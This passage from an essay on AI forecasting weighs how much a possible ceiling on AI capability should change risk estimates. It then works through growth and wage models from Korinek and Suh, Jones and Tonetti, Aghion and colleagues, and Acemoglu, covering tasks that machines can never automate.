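A forecaster would have to be 90% sure of the ceiling to cut a risk to a tenth of its original estimate. A few per cent seems a reasonable probability that AGI is impossible, and that makes almost no difference to whether a 10% risk deserves attention. The probability of benefits that need a machine above the ceiling falls by the same proportion.

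If a ceiling makes an outcome less likely without excluding it, the forecaster has to add the chance that it happens anyway:

chance of the outcome = (1 − *w*) × (chance without the ceiling) + *w* × (chance with it)

If a ceiling would reduce the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 from 62% to 50%, and *w* is 10%, the combined chance is 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 50%, or 60.8%.

The right weight also depends on the outcome, because a higher ceiling excludes fewer outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to a ceiling at AI's December 2026 level, 3% to one that limits expert performance to tasks whose results can be checked, and 5% to one at human level. All three exclude superintelligence, so its probability falls by a tenth. Only the first two prevent machines from replacing nearly all office workers, so the probability of that falls by a twentieth. None excludes a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital,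 so the probability of that stays the same.

The same method works for forecasts of AI's overall impact. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans. That leaves 30% for anything smaller. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

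The panel had become more confident in AI's importance since the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

These percentages presumably already include some doubt about whether AI will keep improving, so anyone discounting them should first ask how much. To see how much a ceiling matters, imagine a forecaster who reached the same numbers without considering one. Suppose the ceiling excludes the top two levels and leaves the ratio between the other two rows unchanged.

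| Impact by 2040 comparable to | No weight on a ceiling | 10% weight | 50% weight | 90% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something smaller than electricity | 30% | 31.6% | 38.1% | 44.5% |
| Electricity | 35% | 36.9% | 44.4% | 52.0% |
| Agriculture | 24% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| The rise of humans | 11% | 9.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% |

A forecaster who gives a ceiling more probability should also give more to an impact like electricity's, because some of the probability from the top two levels has to move there. Someone 90% sure of the ceiling would still give about a 55% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. That chance would be lower if the ceiling were at the level AI reaches in December 2026, because smaller effects would probably become more likely relative to one like electricity's. How much lower depends on what people manage to do with the AI they already have.

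## Growth and wages when some tasks can never be automated

Economists usually represent a limit on AI as a share of tasks that only people can do. Two of the three ceilings in the previous section are below human level, and either would leave such tasks permanently. Forecasters can use that share to calculate how much richer the world could become and what would happen to wages.

### How far output can rise

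Suppose that output depends on many equally important tasks, and that people start by dividing their time equally among them. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If s is 0, it can't at all: a restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter serves only as many tables as the waiter can manage. Substitution gets easier as s rises. The standard formula is

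output = (average over tasks of amount^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

When s is below 1, the power (s−1)/s is negative. An unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so a task that machines do without limit adds nothing to the average, and the scarce tasks determine the result.

Now let machines do a share a of the tasks, free and without limit, while everyone moves to the rest. Each remaining task gets 1/(1−a) times as much labour as before. If output was 1 at the start, it becomes

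((1−a) × (1/(1−a))^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1)) = (1−a)^(−1/(1−s))

With a = 0.8 and s = 0, output rises fivefold, because five times as many people work on each remaining task. With s = 0.5, it rises 25-fold. The extra factor of five comes from using much more of the free tasks to make up for the scarce ones.

| Share of tasks that machines do | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
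| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

These are upper limits, with no estimate of when they might be reached. For comparison, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, a 25-fold rise takes about 163 years.

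The limit also leaves out capital: the machines, buildings and computers that would do the automated tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include it. In their model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With a = 0.8, s = 0.5 and K units of capital per worker,

output per worker = 1 / (0.64/K + 0.04)

This holds once K reaches 4. Below that, machines are so scarce that some people still do tasks that a machine could do.

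| Capital per worker (K) | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 64 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 25 | 25 | 100% |

So output approaches the limit only as people build more machines. If machines are unlimited and some tasks still need people, all the income goes to people, as the last column shows, because they are the only scarce thing left. AI Frontiers' *Benjamin Jones*, a page about an economist who works on these models, reports his similar view that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

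### Weak links

The idea that a few hard-to-improve tasks hold back the whole economy predates language models. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows slowly, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth depends less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

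In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but workers still end up with about two-thirds of all income, because the few things they do are essential and expensive.

Aghion and his colleagues also examine "singularities", in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. If s is below 1 and some essential tasks always need people, this can't happen. They note that whether AI can ever reach human intelligence is "widely debated", and that if it can't, a singularity without any human labour is impossible. But if s is exactly 1, a singularity requires only that a large enough share of tasks be automated, so whether a ceiling on automation prevents runaway growth also depends on s.

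Bottlenecks could also remain even with superintelligence. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations improved modestly, partly because a law of thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI had reached a limit, since an economy can be short of energy or land however capable its AI is.

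Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these bottlenecks "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He also points out that weak links may speed up the risks while they delay the benefits, which matters for forecasts of catastrophe. A company has to get every part of a rocket right for it to work, so a saboteur has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might add little to growth but still help somebody hack a virology laboratory.

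### What the simulations assume

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to quantify weak links. They set s at 0.3, near the average of published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have risen.

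With s at 0.3, making some things free has surprisingly little effect. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% (or 2%, if s is 0.5). If AI did all the work that people do with their minds, which Jones and Tonetti count as a third of the economy, output would rise by

(1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

or about 19% (their draft has 18%). The exponent here is s/(1−s), which is smaller than the 1/(1−s) in the limit above, because they assume that nobody changes jobs. This matters a great deal when machines take over most tasks. If they did 95% of them, output would rise 3.6 times with everyone staying put and 72 times with everyone moving to the other 5%. The small figures are therefore reasonable for the first few years after a sudden advance, but they understate what happens once people have retrained.

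Jones and Tonetti also simulate the rest of this century and beyond, with three possibilities for the long run: people are always needed for 3% of tasks, machines get ever closer to doing every task but never do them all, or machines eventually do every task. They run each simulation at two speeds.

If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. On this path, the three possibilities look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics during that time whether there was a ceiling.

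If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible and means the model has stopped being useful. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. When machines improve this fast, that limit on automation makes an enormous difference within a working lifetime.

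These dates are sensitive to the details. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a response to a talk by Jones, cites growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. That seems right, so the two camps could agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about growth.

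### Whether wages rise or collapse

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages on the way to AGI, which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each, from very little for adding a column of numbers to a lot for walking over rough ground. In their model, the amount of computation machines can handle in a single task grows exponentially, as computing power has.

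The outcome then depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a maximum. If it does, machines eventually reach it and can do everything. Korinek and Suh think a maximum is plausible because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If there is no maximum, machines eventually take over each task, but harder ones always remain for people.

Wages can collapse before machines do everything. While people are scarce compared with machines, automation tends to raise wages, because each worker has more machine output to work with. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into fewer jobs. Labour stops being scarce once

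share of tasks that machines can do ≥ K / (K + 1)

where K is again capital per worker. From then on a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same job. In one example, K is 10 and s is 0.2. Wages climb until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time the share reaches 10/11, or 91%. People in such an economy would see wages rising for decades and might not expect the fall.

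More capital raises this threshold. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which reduces the number of tasks left to people, and saving, which pays for more machines and so makes labor scarce again. They simulate four scenarios, all with s = 0.5.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | When machines can do everything | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum | Never | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
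| Baseline AGI | Has a maximum | After 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Has a maximum | After 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks fall quickly, but a long tail has no maximum | Never | Rises quickly, then more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The limit on output explains the 2% in the first row. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so 1−a shrinks by 1% a year. With s at 0.5, the limit is (1−a)^(−2), which grows by about 2% a year. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages in the collapses fall to a little over a third of their starting level.

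An endless supply of human tasks isn't enough to protect wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios, warns that wages may fall if automation is too quick, even if it never becomes complete. Korinek and Suh derive the thresholds, and their parameters give these results for the long run:

| Share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Growth in wages |
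|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The growth rates are implausibly high because capital builds up very fast in this model, but the pattern is informative. Faster automation is better for workers up to a point, and worse beyond it.

A permanent ceiling on automation would most naturally mean that machines can never do a fixed share of tasks. None of the four scenarios includes such a limit, but the same equations can model one. Suppose that machines quickly learn 95% of tasks and never learn the rest. Labour is then scarce only if there are more than 19 units of capital per worker, and the model starts with 4.6. So despite the ceiling, wages would collapse at first and stay low until the capital stock had roughly quadrupled, which could cause workers serious hardship. After that, wages would rise and eventually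 settle at about 35 times their starting level.

Korinek and Suh also consider things that machines can't produce, such as land and minerals. If these account for a tenth of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The supply of human tasks is still endless, but the shortage of land and minerals slows the building of machines, so automation outpaces it. This is a serious problem for the conclusion that people will prosper as long as machines can't do everything. Faster research could offset the shortage. Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover if AI also automates the work of making discoveries, though they don't combine this with scarce land and minerals in one model.

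A society could also choose to limit automation. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people choose to keep human, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest possible wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything it could have produced.

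### Acemoglu's small estimate

People who doubt that AI will transform the economy often cite a much smaller figure from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how small improvements add up:

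gain in productivity = share of the economy that AI affects × average cost saving there

According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20% of American job tasks. He also assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. A gain of 0.66% then implies an average saving of about 14%:

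0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0066

This calculation estimates what firms will find worth doing with AI over ten years, given the tools and prices in the studies that Acemoglu used. It doesn't imply that AI can't do the other 95.4%. If AI affected 20% of the economy and cut costs there by 30%, the same formula would give 6%.

Other economists have used Acemoglu's method and found larger effects. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the framework with newer studies, and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves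 out the most important ways AI could affect it. The objection is fair if somebody uses the 0.66% as a forecast of everything AI will do, but the figure is more defensible as an estimate of what firms would save by using early-2020s AI for existing tasks.

A forecaster can accept Acemoglu's estimate and also expect AGI in 2050, because the estimate covers a ten-year period that will have ended by then. So counting it as evidence for a ceiling would be a mistake.

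### Nobody knows the share

The models of permanent weak links depend on the share of tasks that machines can never do, which economists have no way of measuring. Jones and Tonetti choose their three long-run possibilities "to be agnostic". They calibrate their model carefully to the past, though they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. As they say, they can't necessarily infer what happens in the long run from data about the past. Korinek and Suh likewise choose whether to assume that complexity has a maximum, and then work out the consequences.

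The arguments for impossibility don't supply the figure either. Lucas and Searle don't identify any paid work that only people could do, and van Rooij and colleagues would rule out only machines that behave like us. Landgrebe and Smith come closest, with their claim about open, changing situations, but they don't say what share of jobs consists of such situations, or how much of each job a machine could do while a person did the rest.

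How far output can rise depends heavily on the share of tasks that will always need people. With s at 0.5, output can rise at most 400-fold if that share is 5%, and at most 10,000-fold if it is 1%. A proof that machines can never do every task would not rule out either share.

Jones and Tonetti give some examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. These examples are sensible, but the tasks could still be automated later. The reasons people will keep doing them also differ. Robots are currently too clumsy to do an electrician's work, whereas football spectators want to watch people and would still want to if robots could play well.

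The share can also change even if no machine learns to do the difficult task. Ports once needed crowds of dockers to carry sacks and crates of every shape. Shippers then began packing the goods into standard steel boxes that a crane could lift, so nobody had to build a robot that could carry the sacks and crates. Builders might similarly design houses that a simple robot could wire, even if no robot could ever wire the old ones. Jones and Tonetti treat changes like this as new procedures for the same task. That is a reasonable simplification, but it means that a limit in their model is permanent only if no machine ever does the task the way people do and nobody ever finds a way around it.

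The value of s is uncertain for the same reason. Economists estimate it from decades in which people did most of the difficult work, and s might be higher when firms have a strong reason to redesign everything around machines. If machines do 80% of tasks, raising s from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the limit from 25 times to about 214 times.

Whether AGI is possible also doesn't determine the share of work that stays with people. Even if AI matched people at all cognitive tasks, people might still have to fit pipes. And AGI might be impossible only because AI can't acquire a few abilities that hardly any job requires. Forecasters therefore need separate probabilities for AGI and for the share of work that stays with people.

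Averaging over those probabilities can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that people will always be needed for 20% of tasks and for 1%. With s at 0.5, the limits are 25 times and 10,000 times, and their average is about 5,000 times, which matches neither case. Reporting the two cases separately, with the wages and amount of capital in each, is better.
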